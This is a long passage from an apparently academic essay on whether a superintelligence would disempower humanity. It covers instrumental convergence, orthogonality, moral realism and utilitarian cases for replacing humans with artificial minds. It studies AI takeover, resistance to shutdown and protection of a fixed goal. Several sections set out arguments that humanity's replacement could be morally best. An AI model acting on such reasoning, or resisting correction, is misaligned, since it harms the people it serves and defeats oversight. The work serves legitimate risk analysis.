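Thorstad argues that predicting catastrophe requires the claim that a superintelligence would disempower humanity, and that this claim doesn't follow from the usefulness of power. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people pursue money to some extent, but few rob banks. Hardly anyone seeks permanent control of humanity, and most people don't find the idea appealing.

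A common informal argument is that people will build misaligned AIs, whose goals are undesirable from a human point of view, and that these AIs will seek power at humanity's expense. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned, but that alone is no reason to expect catastrophe. The argument works only if the AI gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or wants something else so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh disempowering humans.

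Thorstad thinks the usual examples of such extreme faults involve crude instructions or very simple systems. One agent trained to open chests with keys learned to pursue the keys themselves and ignored the chests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours because it was told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He expects systems with broad training to avoid mistakes like these.

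The refusal is weak evidence about conduct, since a model can describe what people value without pursuing it. Slight misalignment can also have large effects, as it did for the agent that overvalued one of four attributes by 1 per cent. An AI that slightly overvalued tea might fill the world with people drinking tea, if it could convert everything else they value into tea-drinking at a constant rate. That is a strong assumption, and Thorstad is right that it needs an argument.

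His objections to the theorems are more damaging. An AI that wanted to save the whales would also have a reason to resist shutdown, because it couldn't save any once it was shut down. The results about shutdown might therefore explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but they don't explain why it would try.

The results also depend on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave, each containing something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If this prediction is right, engineers have an easy way to keep AIs from causing harm. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would see little difference between Dreamland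 and shutdown, then the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

Counting shuffled reward functions has a similar weakness. A decent person could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. If we shuffle the values that this person gives to the four acts, a crime ranks highest in 18 of the 24 possible orders. But this doesn't mean that decent people have a three-in-four chance of being criminals, because their values came from a process that favoured some results over others. So would an AI's. Turner and colleagues accept part of this point, since they write that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some shuffles may be more likely than others.

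### Goals drawn at random

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He finds that even this assumption supports little of Bostrom's list, because something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. A billion dollars might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to earn it, since he might fail and would rather spend the time on other things. An AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible shouldn't stop to hoard resources, since that would delay the delivery.

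Gallow defines "random" desires by giving each possible world a desirability. He assumes that all worlds have the same expected desirability, that values above this expected value are as likely as values equally far below it, and that knowing how much the agent likes some worlds doesn't help predict how much it likes the others. He proves that in any one-off decision, such an agent is as likely to prefer one option to another as the reverse. For example, it is as likely to leave a power station alone as to take it over.

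With three or more options, a bias appears towards those that leave less to chance. If the desirability of every world follows the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the agent's expected utility for option *a* is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_{w}P(w\mid a)^2}$$

An option certain to lead to one world has a spread of σ, but one equally likely to lead to any of four worlds has a spread of only σ/2, because good and bad worlds tend to cancel out. A wider spread makes an option more likely to be the best available, and also more likely to be the worst. This doesn't clearly favour survival, because a novel and disruptive agent might leave more to chance by staying alive than by destroying itself.

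Gallow also finds biases towards keeping one's desires and towards having more choices later, but none towards resources, technology or survival as such. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that rationality requires keeping one's desires. Having more choices is different from having power over people, and Thorstad reports Gallow's point that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's choices, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

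These results depend on how the goals are distributed. In Gallow's model, a world in which an AI makes a million paperclips in a factory it seized is different from one in which it makes them in a factory it bought, and an agent that likes one world is no more likely to like the other. Such an agent may care about every step for its own sake, so hardly anything is merely a means. But a paperclip maximiser values both worlds equally. Gallow argues that real agents face real worlds in full detail, and that an AI calculating π might not want to stop to repurpose humanity's atoms. This is possible, but power becomes more useful the less a goal depends on how its results come about.

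*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the related difficulty that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what promoting a goal means, and it questions whether existing accounts support any dangerous convergence. For the kind of optimiser this argument assumes, a natural answer is that a means promotes the goal if it raises the expected score, but that doesn't settle which means raise it.

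*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a limited version of convergence. Tarsney too draws goals at random, but he attaches utilities only to final outcomes, and several routes may lead to the same outcome. He assumes that the distribution from which he draws utility functions treats all outcomes alike, rules out no pattern of utilities in advance, and gives zero probability to indifference between all outcomes. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes ("lotteries"). The agent's attraction to power depends on how "wider" is defined.

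| What the more powerful position offers | How a random agent responds |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other position offers, and some more | Is more likely than not to choose it |
| Lotteries that extend beyond the other position's in every direction | Is almost certain to choose it |
| Extra lotteries, but only after relabelling the outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose it as the other |
| An extension in every direction, but only after relabelling the outcomes | Is more likely than not to choose it |

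Money, energy and computing power can extend an agent's options in almost every direction. Survival is also usually better than destruction, if a surviving agent could do nothing and get the same probabilities of each outcome as if it had been destroyed.

However, Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can both cover every pair and predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one outcome and has an equal chance of each of the other nine. In position B, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, which gives that outcome a chance of 1/4 and the rest 1/12 each. An agent that hates one outcome and is equally happy with the other nine can expect a utility of 1 in A and 11/12 in B. An agent that wants one outcome and values nothing else can expect 1/9 in A and 1/4 in B. An agent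 that is easy to please therefore prefers A and one that is hard to please prefers B, so predicting the choice requires knowing something about the agent's goals.

This ambiguity disappears when power is absolute, because an agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome for certain, and no expected-utility maximiser can do better. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, and an agent that would otherwise have very little influence might give up a lot or take large risks to get it. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of an AI with a good chance of near-absolute power than that of an AI among many rivals. Among rivals, seeking power is risky and may rule out pleasant alternatives such as a quiet private life.

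### Using power that people have granted

A superintelligence to which people have ceded control already has something close to absolute power, so it doesn't need a motive to seize it. Even a system that would never have sought power would be in the position of the manager in Tegmark's story, who has the valley and has to decide what to do with it.

A simple inequality helps to separate seizing power from using it. Let *b* be the gain to the agent's goal from taking something people need, *k* the costs and risks of taking it, *h* the harm to people, and λ the weight that the goal gives to that harm. The agent takes it if

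$$b > k + \lambda h$$

Before a handover, *k* includes the effort of overpowering people and the risk of failure. A handover removes most of *k* but doesn't change λ. Gallow would add that *k* need not fall to zero, because a cost is whatever the agent doesn't want, and intelligence alone doesn't determine what it wants. But a system that controls the world's machines could have some of them dam rivers while others calculated π, so under many goals it would have no reason to count the damming as a cost.

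After the handover, a superintelligence could still have one power-related motive for conflict with humans. People who can't take back control might try to build a rival superintelligence or sabotage power lines. A system that expected this would have a reason to restrict them, though not necessarily to kill them. Bostrom had this threat in mind, and it shrinks as the handover becomes more complete.

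Thorstad's point about robbing banks concerns λ, so it also applies to using power. Someone too scrupulous to rob a bank would probably not empty the customers' accounts if they became its manager. Likewise, an AI with a decent concern for people wouldn't flood their valleys just because it could. But an unscrupulous manager can steal much more easily than a robber, which is why banks have auditors. After a handover, nobody could audit the superintelligence and overrule it, so people would depend entirely on its scruples.

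His demand for evidence that AIs would go as far as disempowering humanity is somewhat weaker here, because people have already given up their power. The system could harm them without any such ambitious goal if it had a use for their land, energy or water and gave too little weight to their loss. His objection to counting goals still applies, however. Even if most conceivable goals are incompatible with human interests, training may be unlikely to produce one of those goals.

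Gallow's random agent is less reassuring after a handover than before it. If the agent can only flood a particular valley or leave it dry, it is equally likely to prefer either. A superintelligence in control would have far more than two options. Suppose it could bring about any of a million arrangements of the Earth's surface with certainty, and people could live decently in a thousand of them. If its desires for all the arrangements had the same distribution, there would be a one in a thousand chance that its favourite was one where people could live decently. This calculation assumes random desires but no bias towards power. Gallow thinks it is fair to doubt that the desires would be random, since an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it might want. Training on human writing would probably favour arrangements with people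 in them, but only evidence about actual systems can establish how strongly.

Tarsney distinguishes the harm an AI might do in gaining power from the harm it might do by achieving its ultimate goals afterwards, and his theorems concern only the attraction of power. He also observes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. In his example, friends ordering a pizza all want mushrooms and green peppers, but each would accept whatever toppings any other proposed. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza, and they all get what they want. After ceding control, people would have to accept the superintelligence's choices whether they liked them or not, so they would do well only if it wanted something they could live with. Land, energy and matter are also harder to share than influence among friends, because one use can rule out another, as when flooding a valley destroys its pasture.

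The amount a superintelligence would take depends on how much its goal can use. Delivering a quart of milk takes a van and some fuel. Calculating digits of π has no stopping point, since another computer always yields more digits. Even a limited goal can require a lot of resources if the agent maximises its expected score. Such an agent might build a second dairy to raise the chance of a successful delivery from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent, and a third to raise it further. If *k* and λ are both zero, even the smallest improvement justifies taking what people need. The fourth premise is therefore strong for a powerful optimiser that gives people no weight, even if its goal sounds modest. It is much weaker for one that stops when the result is good enough, or one that cares about people a little. A system that can draw on other planets may gain so little from any one valley that even slight concern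 for the people living there would outweigh the gain.

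## Whether moral knowledge would lead a superintelligence to protect humans

A superintelligence with other planets to draw on might leave people unharmed if it cared about them even slightly, and it might come to care by learning what is right. But the argument's fifth premise is that moral knowledge would not correct a harmful goal. This premise is false only if a superintelligence would come to pursue what is right and what is right includes looking after humans. Someone who gives the first condition a 60 per cent chance, and the second a 60 per cent chance if the first is true, should give moral knowledge only a 36 per cent chance of protecting people.

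### The orthogonality thesis

The usual support for the premise is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom holds that high intelligence, like low, "could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He says "more or less" because there are a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

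The words "in principle" matter more, because they limit the thesis to what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes the claim that high intelligence can be combined with almost any motivation from the much stronger claim that it is about equally likely to come with any motivation. The fifth premise is also a claim about likelihood, though a weaker one. It requires only that a superintelligence with a harmful goal would usually keep it, however much it learned about ethics. So a critic could agree with Bostrom that a wicked superintelligence is possible but reject the premise by arguing that such a machine would be very rare.

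One argument for the thesis comes from David Hume, who thought that beliefs, including beliefs about what is good, cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom thinks Hume's view supports the thesis, but he doesn't depend on it. Even if some moral beliefs can motivate without a desire, a superintelligence might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. It might also work so differently from a human mind that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs and desires.

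Bostrom illustrates the difference between intelligence and good sense with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit. This man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but observes that the man could still be superb at planning.

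*The domain of orthogonality* argues, against Bostrom, that self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large share of the possible combinations of goals and intelligence. This seems right for any agent that fully understands such truths. Bostrom's defence depends on agents that plan brilliantly without understanding them, but it isn't obvious that a machine could be far better than humans in virtually every domain and still lack that understanding.

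### Moral reasoning as part of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, base an objection on this point. They distinguish instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to reach a given goal, from general intelligence, which can also consider whether the goal is worth reaching. For example, an adult playing chess against a small child may decide that the purpose of the game is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

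Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. People who worry about such machines suppose it could work out that it can't win if someone switches it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and even that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can think about so much besides Go would never think that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. They conclude that the standard argument for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. A machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, but the orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence.

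This objection's question about promises applies to a handover, because a superintelligence would presumably be better at ethics than any human philosopher. Another part of the objection doesn't apply, since people can give control to a system that could never have taken it.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that being able to consider a thought is different from accepting it. For example, a more intelligent machine can consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, but is less likely to conclude that it is true. Whether the machine should conclude that keeping promises is better depends on what "better" means. If it means "leads to more wins at Go", and keeping promises doesn't change the number of wins, the claim is false and a clever machine will reject it. If it means "breaks fewer of the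 Ten Commandments", the machine can accept the claim and go on playing Go, because it doesn't care about them.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a machine devoted to making paperclips couldn't come to see that preserving ecosystems was a worthier goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have had paperclips as its ultimate goal. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He concedes that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that machines can have ultimate goals that no insight would change, which his opponents doubt.

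The philosopher Peter Railton suggested in 2020 that moral and intellectual abilities develop from a common source. His evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. Perhaps a mind learns to respond to the ethical features of a situation much as it learns to respond to evidence, so that engineers could not easily remove one ability without damaging the other. This gives a reason to expect moral ability by default, but Railton doesn't claim that an immoral superintelligence is impossible. His suggestion is therefore more relevant to the fifth premise than to Bostrom's thesis.

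In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Dung answers both objections by distinguishing understanding morality from caring about it. A superintelligence might write the world's best ethics papers and give flawless advice about what people ought to do without wanting to follow that advice itself. It could reconsider its ultimate goal, but it would usually have the reason Omohundro and Bostrom give for keeping it.

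But people do change their ultimate goals, so Dung needs to explain why a machine would be different. He suggests that the human equivalent of a machine's ultimate goal might be a basic drive, such as the need for food or oxygen, which nobody gives up after reflection. This is not very convincing, because hunger strikers overrule the drive to eat for moral reasons, even though they still feel hungry. He suggests more plausibly that a machine's goals may come from a part of its training that has little to do with its reasoning, whereas goals and reasoning may be more closely connected in people.

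Psychopaths are only partial evidence for Railton. Their deficits may show that moral concern and other abilities often develop together, but a psychopath who can plan a fraud and keep it going for years is quite intelligent and has very little concern for his victims. Intelligence and moral concern would have to be much more closely linked than this for high intelligence to make a machine safe.

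### From moral truth to moral motives

A more ambitious argument, which Häggström examined in 2018, tries to connect moral knowledge directly to action. It has three premises:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them (moral realism).
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent can discover which ones.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it (a strong form of moral internalism).

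The "Moral Realism Tall Order" is Häggström's name for the combination of views needed to conclude that a superintelligence would learn what it ought to do and be motivated to do it. He is sceptical of this combination but thinks nobody should give it a probability of zero.

Each premise is fairly popular on its own. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65.35 per cent of metaethicists (philosophers who study the nature of morality) accepted or leaned towards moral realism. For internalism the figure was 41.18 per cent, slightly below the 44.80 per cent for externalism, the view that someone can sincerely judge an act to be right and feel no pull towards it. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both realism and internalism. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower. This is a reason not to treat the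 combination as the default view, although the share of philosophers who hold a view isn't the probability that it is true.

Many internalists also hold something weaker than the third premise. Some say that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, which a machine might not be. Others say that stronger motives can override the moral one. In the earlier inequality, *b* > *k* + λ*h*, such a motive makes λ, the weight the machine gives to harming people, greater than zero but not large enough to stop a machine that has a great deal to gain.

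Dung argues that people would not be safe even if strong internalism were true. His example is the amoralist, a person who understands ethical theory very well but feels no inclination to act on it, such as a professor of moral philosophy who doesn't care about being moral. Strong internalists usually accept that such people exist but deny that they make genuine moral judgements. On their view, a professor like this who says "I ought to keep my promise" doesn't fully mean it, and is perhaps only reporting what other people call right. Strong internalism is therefore compatible with a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the superintelligence did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong.

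A system could be incapable of genuine moral judgement and still be the most capable thing on Earth when people handed over control. An internalist might argue that such a system isn't superhuman in ethics and therefore isn't a superintelligence, but refusing to call it one wouldn't reduce the danger.

A realist could appeal to psychology instead of the meaning of moral judgement, and claim that anyone who understood pain well enough would come to care about it wherever it occurred. Dung's amoralist doesn't refute this, since most human amoralists may have understood too little. But skilled torturers need to understand pain rather well, and that understanding doesn't seem to deter them. Defenders of the claim would have to explain what further understanding torturers lack, and why a machine would need it for any other purpose.

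Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, compares moral truths, if they exist, to mathematical truths, which humans, machines and extraterrestrials could all discover. She thinks this would give humans and AI a decent chance of agreeing about morality. But she also argues that a free agent can know its duty and not do it, whereas nobody can break a law of physics. On her view, a superintelligence that understood ethics perfectly would still have to choose whether to act on it.

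### Values that develop with intelligence

Dung thinks critics of orthogonality should instead look for evidence that a system can't acquire certain abilities unless it has certain goals. He thinks much current AI research suggests the opposite. In reinforcement learning, the same methods can train a system to score highly on almost any reward function. Game-playing systems have become extremely good at collecting points by going in circles forever, which no sensible player would aim to do.

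Dung says this evidence has limits. He uses "goal" to mean a pattern in behaviour, so he counts the reward function as the system's ultimate goal. Nobody yet knows whether a wide range of reward functions could also produce the ability to handle complex tasks throughout the real world. If only a few could, general intelligence would indirectly restrict which goals a system could have. His reasoning might not apply at all to a superintelligence that learned mainly by imitating examples.

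Heylighen argues that intelligence and values can't be separated in practice. Any real situation offers far too many possible actions and consequences for a computer to examine, a difficulty that AI researchers call the frame problem. An intelligent system therefore needs values to determine what deserves attention. A machine guided only by a formula for paperclips would have to work out how every event in the world might affect their number, which no physical computer could do. He thinks that language models avoid this problem because they absorb values from human writing, and that the orthogonality thesis therefore does not apply to them.

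If he is right, the single-minded calculator in the thought experiments is unrealistic. But a superintelligence could know what matters to people without caring about it, as a successful con artist does. Betley and colleagues' experiment with insecure code also suggests that values absorbed from text may be easier to change than knowledge.

Social life might also produce moral values in machines, as it did in humans. Sekatskaya compares this with the way sharks and dolphins separately evolved streamlined bodies. Any species that lives in groups is likely to develop a rule against killing its own members, because groups without one tend to die out. AI systems that had to cooperate to survive might develop similar rules or keep those they had learned from people. But these rules might not protect humans from a superintelligence that doesn't need their cooperation. A rule against killing members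 of one's own group doesn't protect outsiders, as the history of warfare shows, and the machine might not count humans as members.

Sekatskaya answers the worry that a machine would delete its moral values by imagining a pill that would make people stop caring about babies and perhaps enjoy killing them. Decent people would refuse it, even if they were offered a reward and guaranteed no consequences for themselves, because they care about babies now. By the same reasoning, a paperclip maximiser would protect its goal. The argument suggests that a superintelligence that already cared about people would probably want to keep caring, but it gives no reason to expect that one that didn't care would start to. Sekatskaya adds that a machine will keep human values only if they are truly its own, and she doubts that training under the threat of modification can achieve this.

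Häggström, crediting the idea to the researcher Stuart Armstrong, suggests picturing an agent's goal as a point that may move as the agent reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the point can come to rest at almost any goal. If the Tall Order is true, there is one resting place, the correct morality, and every sufficiently intelligent agent ends up there. Alternatively, there might be a moderate number of resting places, each attracting the goals that start near it. In that case, reflection could turn slightly faulty values into good ones and very bad values into something equally bad.

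### Whether reflection leads to one morality

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, examines whether reflection would lead most people with power to hold the correct view of what makes the future good and want to act on it, given reasonably good conditions and superintelligent advisers. It is mainly about people but notes that the same question can be asked about aliens and AIs. Some readers of earlier drafts thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what was best and bringing it about. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt this, and their reasons are relevant here because a dictator is probably the closest human parallel to a superintelligence in full control.

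People with very different outlooks already agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. That agreement may break down once people can pursue their ultimate aims directly. For example, a life designed for the greatest pleasure might become uniform bliss with hardly any preferences. Someone who thinks wellbeing consists in getting what one wants would find such a life nearly worthless. Present agreement also reflects how little moral thinking anyone has done. Small differences in outlook may grow with further thought, just as two walkers who set off from the same place in directions one degree apart are about 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres but about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles.

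Forethought thinks agreement is more likely if moral realism is true, but it expects the correct moral view to strike most people as weird or even alien. They might then believe it without wanting to act on it. If internalism is also true, believing it would change what they wanted, so they might prefer not to learn what it is, much as people avoid being lectured about how much they should give to charity.

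The same problem could affect a superintelligence if strong internalism is true and the machine protects its ultimate goal. It could foresee that a sincere inquiry into ethics might change that goal, and it would judge the change by the goal it has now. It would therefore have a reason to study what people believe about right and wrong, which helps it predict them, without asking which of those beliefs are true. The version of internalism that makes moral knowledge most effective at changing behavior therefore also gives a machine with a bad goal the strongest reason to avoid that knowledge.

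If moral realism is false, people who reflect on their values may not all reach the same conclusions. On the simplest alternative, what is good for each person is whatever that person prefers, and people clearly prefer different things. On a more sophisticated alternative, what is good for each person is what they would prefer after ideal reflection. But people would have to decide how to reflect, including how much weight to give their first reactions and how far they were willing to move from their original views. Forethought sees no reason why people who made different choices about this would reach the same result. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians, and so wanted as much happiness as possible, might disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or machine produce them most efficiently.

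If moral realism is false, the values a superintelligence ended up with would depend on the values it started with. There is a reasonable case that moral knowledge would improve a superintelligence that already had roughly decent values, but a much weaker case that it would correct one that didn't. Even the optimistic case assumes that a moral superintelligence would be good for people.

### A correct morality without people

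Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, whoever has it. Suppose that *R*ₕ is the energy people use, *R*ₘ is the energy conscious artificial minds use, and *e*ₕ and *e*ₘ are the amounts of welfare that each unit of energy produces in the two cases. The total is

$$W = e_h R_h + e_m R_m, \qquad R_h + R_m = R$$

When *R* is fixed, this total is greatest if all the energy goes to whichever group has the higher *e*, however small the difference.

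In an invented example, each person uses 2,000 watts for food, heating, transport and so on, and enjoys one unit of welfare a year. An artificial mind runs on 20 watts and enjoys two units. The energy budget is 16 trillion watts, enough for 8 billion people.

| Use of the energy | People | Artificial minds | Welfare per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All for people | 8 billion | 0 | 8 billion |
| Half for each | 4 billion | 400 billion | 804 billion |
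| All for artificial minds | 0 | 800 billion | 1,600 billion |

Replacing humanity multiplies total welfare by 200. If the replacement also caused each person enough suffering to cancel out 40 years of good life, the extra welfare would make up for it in about 73 days.

A larger energy supply wouldn't protect people under this theory. The Sun gives out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so a superintelligence that collected all of it could support 8 billion people with roughly four parts in 100 trillion. But it could still gain 1,592 billion units of welfare a year by giving that share to artificial minds instead. By the theory's standard, this gain is worth 199 times as much as all of humanity's welfare, and the fact that it is small relative to the total is no reason to forgo it.

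Bostrom discusses a still more extreme possibility in *Superintelligence*, involving "hedonium", his term for matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are very far from this arrangement, so a superintelligence that accepted hedonistic utilitarianism would have strong moral reasons to turn people into something better at feeling pleasure. Tegmark remarks that humans aren't the optimal solution to any well-defined physics problem. Similarly, if the right moral goal is to maximise a quantity, even a good one such as happiness, humans are unlikely to be the best way to produce it.

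The example assumes that artificial minds can feel anything. If they can't, *e*ₘ is zero and the case for replacing people disappears. A superintelligence might also be wrong about consciousness, and then it would replace humanity with machines that enjoyed nothing. The calculation assumes as well that more of the same kind of life is always equally valuable. Suppose instead that variety matters, so that the value of each kind of life grows only with the square root of the welfare it contains:

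$$V = \sqrt{e_h R_h} + \sqrt{e_m R_m}$$

The best division then gives each kind a share of the energy in proportion to its efficiency, which leaves people with 1/201 of it. That share of 16 trillion watts would support only about 40 million people, but the same share of the Sun's whole output would support far more people than have ever lived.

Some philosophers have argued for replacing humanity. Derek Shiller's 2017 article *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* starts from the principle that people should provide a much better world for future generations if they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice. Shiller argues that if artificial creatures could live much better lives than humans, humanity should bring about its own extinction and leave the planet's resources to them. The sacrifice is small only if the change is gentle, for instance if people stop having children and live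 out their lives in comfort.

The entrepreneur and writer Daniel Faggella uses the term "worthy successor" for an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, instead of humanity, determine the future of life. He wants it to be conscious and to keep developing new abilities, so a mindless paperclip maximiser wouldn't qualify. Neither Faggella nor Shiller regards the end of human control as a failure in itself. When considering advanced AI, Faggella is mainly concerned with whether the beings that inherit the future deserve it, and Shiller with whether their lives would be better than human ones.

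Müller and Cannon also see some merit in the claim that human extinction would be ethically best, although they don't advocate it. They add that, if the claim were true, "risk" would be the wrong word for extinction. Dung similarly writes that people probably ought not to resist a superintelligence that ended humanity because doing so was morally good. But whether an outcome excludes human interests is a different question from whether it is wrong, so Tegmark's prediction would still come true if a superintelligence replaced everyone for excellent moral reasons.

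### What is best and what is permissible

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers telling an AI to do whatever is morally right, using its superior judgement to work out what that is. This could be terrible for people if the right act is always the one with the best results. He therefore also considers a less demanding instruction, which is to do what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer (an idea he takes from Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition), so long as this is morally permissible. Most people think that many acts that fall short of the best are still permissible. For example, giving a kidney to a stranger may be the best thing someone could do, but it isn't wrong to keep it.

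If this is true of humanity as a whole, people might be morally entitled to go on existing even though other beings would make better use of the Sun. But the less demanding instruction, "do what is permissible", would protect them only if the correct morality permits acts that fall short of the best. Strict utilitarianism doesn't, because it permits only the best available act. If it is correct, a superintelligence told to do what is permissible would fill the universe with hedonium, just as it would if told to do what is best.

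Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people might agree to turn almost all of the accessible universe into hedonium, matter arranged to maximise pleasure, but keep a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, where humans and other animals could flourish for billions of years. About 100 billion galaxies would still go to maximising pleasure. A strictly utilitarian superintelligence would not keep this preserve for its own sake, because converting it too would produce more pleasure.

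Häggström argues that if hedonistic utilitarianism and the Tall Order are both true, building a superintelligence dooms humanity whatever goal its designers choose. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true but the Tall Order is false, the designers may be able to determine the machine's goal, and they must decide between what is best for people and what is best for the universe. A morally indifferent machine would then be safer for people than a morally perfect one, provided someone had given it a goal that favoured people.

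Forethought discusses a similar division as a trade between groups of people with different moral views. Those with ordinary views might take the Milky Way and total utilitarians the other galaxies, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He now puts it at 5 to 10 per cent, partly because of arguments about such trades. But a trade requires each side to have something the other wants. People who had ceded control would have nothing to offer, so they would need to secure the compromise beforehand.

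### Rights, existing people and moral uncertainty

Rights protect people more than utilitarianism does. Most people think it is wrong to kill one patient to save five others with her organs, and they would surely also think it wrong to kill 8 billion people to make room for 800 billion happier minds. If the correct morality includes a right not to be killed that holds even when breaking it would do more good, a superintelligence that followed it would not kill the people already alive.

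But a right not to be killed protects individuals, and the human species could die out without anyone's right being violated. This would happen if everyone freely chose to have no children, perhaps because artificial companions were so delightful. A right to have children would not prevent it, since nobody would be stopping people from having them. The artificial minds might have rights too. Sekatskaya argues that sufficiently developed digital agents would deserve legal protection. Humans could then be a small minority among beings with equally good claims to energy and land.

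On a person-affecting view, what matters about a choice is how it affects people who already exist. The 800 billion minds don't exist yet, so their happiness is no reason to create them, while the people who would die to make room for them lose everything. The option with the highest total in the table therefore becomes the worst. This reply avoids the case for replacement without needing an absolute prohibition.

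This view protects only the present generation, however. A superintelligence that cared only about people alive at the handover might look after them perfectly and not object to their being the last. The view also seems wrong in more familiar cases, since it gives no reason to store nuclear waste safely if a leak would harm only people born 500 years from now. Philosophers have versions that count future people in some circumstances, but the more weight a version gives to people who don't yet exist, the more carefully its defenders must explain why happier artificial minds don't count in the same way. Once artificial minds exist, for whatever reason, a version that counts them as people must also give weight to their interests.

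Doubt about which theory is right might seem to favour keeping humanity, since few people are confident utilitarians. In fact this depends on how an agent handles the doubt. Suppose a superintelligence gives total utilitarianism a probability of *p* and a person-affecting view the rest, measures both in the same units of welfare, and maximises the expected total. It favours replacement if

$$1{,}592\,p > 8\,(1-p)$$

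where the figures are billions of units a year. This is true whenever *p* is above half a per cent. The theory with the most at stake wins even though the agent considers it almost certainly false.

One way to avoid this result is to let moral theories bargain like parties in a parliament, with seats in proportion to their probabilities. Total utilitarians with 10 per cent of the seats couldn't impose their programme, but they might get the distant galaxies by giving up their claim to the Earth. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, favour a parliamentary approach to aligning AI on the basis of evolutionary debunking arguments. These arguments cast doubt on moral beliefs by pointing out that people may hold them because they helped their ancestors reproduce, whether or not they are true. The belief that humans matter more than other beings is an obvious target. A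 superintelligence persuaded by such an argument might give views that favour humans fewer seats than people would like.

An uncertain superintelligence would also have a good reason to wait. It could replace people later if the case for doing so turned out to be sound, but it could not easily bring the same people back after a mistake, and keeping them in the meantime would take almost none of its resources. This reason applies only while the uncertainty lasts, so it would not restrain a superintelligence for long if it settled its moral questions quickly.

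## Whether an indifferent superintelligence would still spare humans

A superintelligence might have practical reasons to leave people alone even if moral knowledge never motivated it. The argument's sixth premise is that no such reason would protect them. Critics answer that a superintelligence could spare humanity using almost none of its resources, that it might gain more from trading with people than from killing them, or that a prudent machine would treat the weak well in case someone stronger was watching.

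### The price of leaving people alone

Seen from the Sun, Earth is a tiny disc. The share of sunlight that falls on it is the area of that disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance:

$$\frac{\pi r^2}{4\pi d^2} = \left(\frac{6.4\times 10^{6}}{2\times 1.5\times 10^{11}}\right)^2 \approx 4.5\times 10^{-10}$$

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. A superintelligence could surround the Sun with solar collectors, leave a gap for the light that reaches Earth, and lose almost no energy.

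Nate Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that a truly indifferent AI would use both the Sun and Earth's plants and animals for energy, because it would gain whenever living things contained more energy than it took to collect them. He also argues that people would freeze to death even if the AI never touched Earth, because its solar collectors would block the sunlight.

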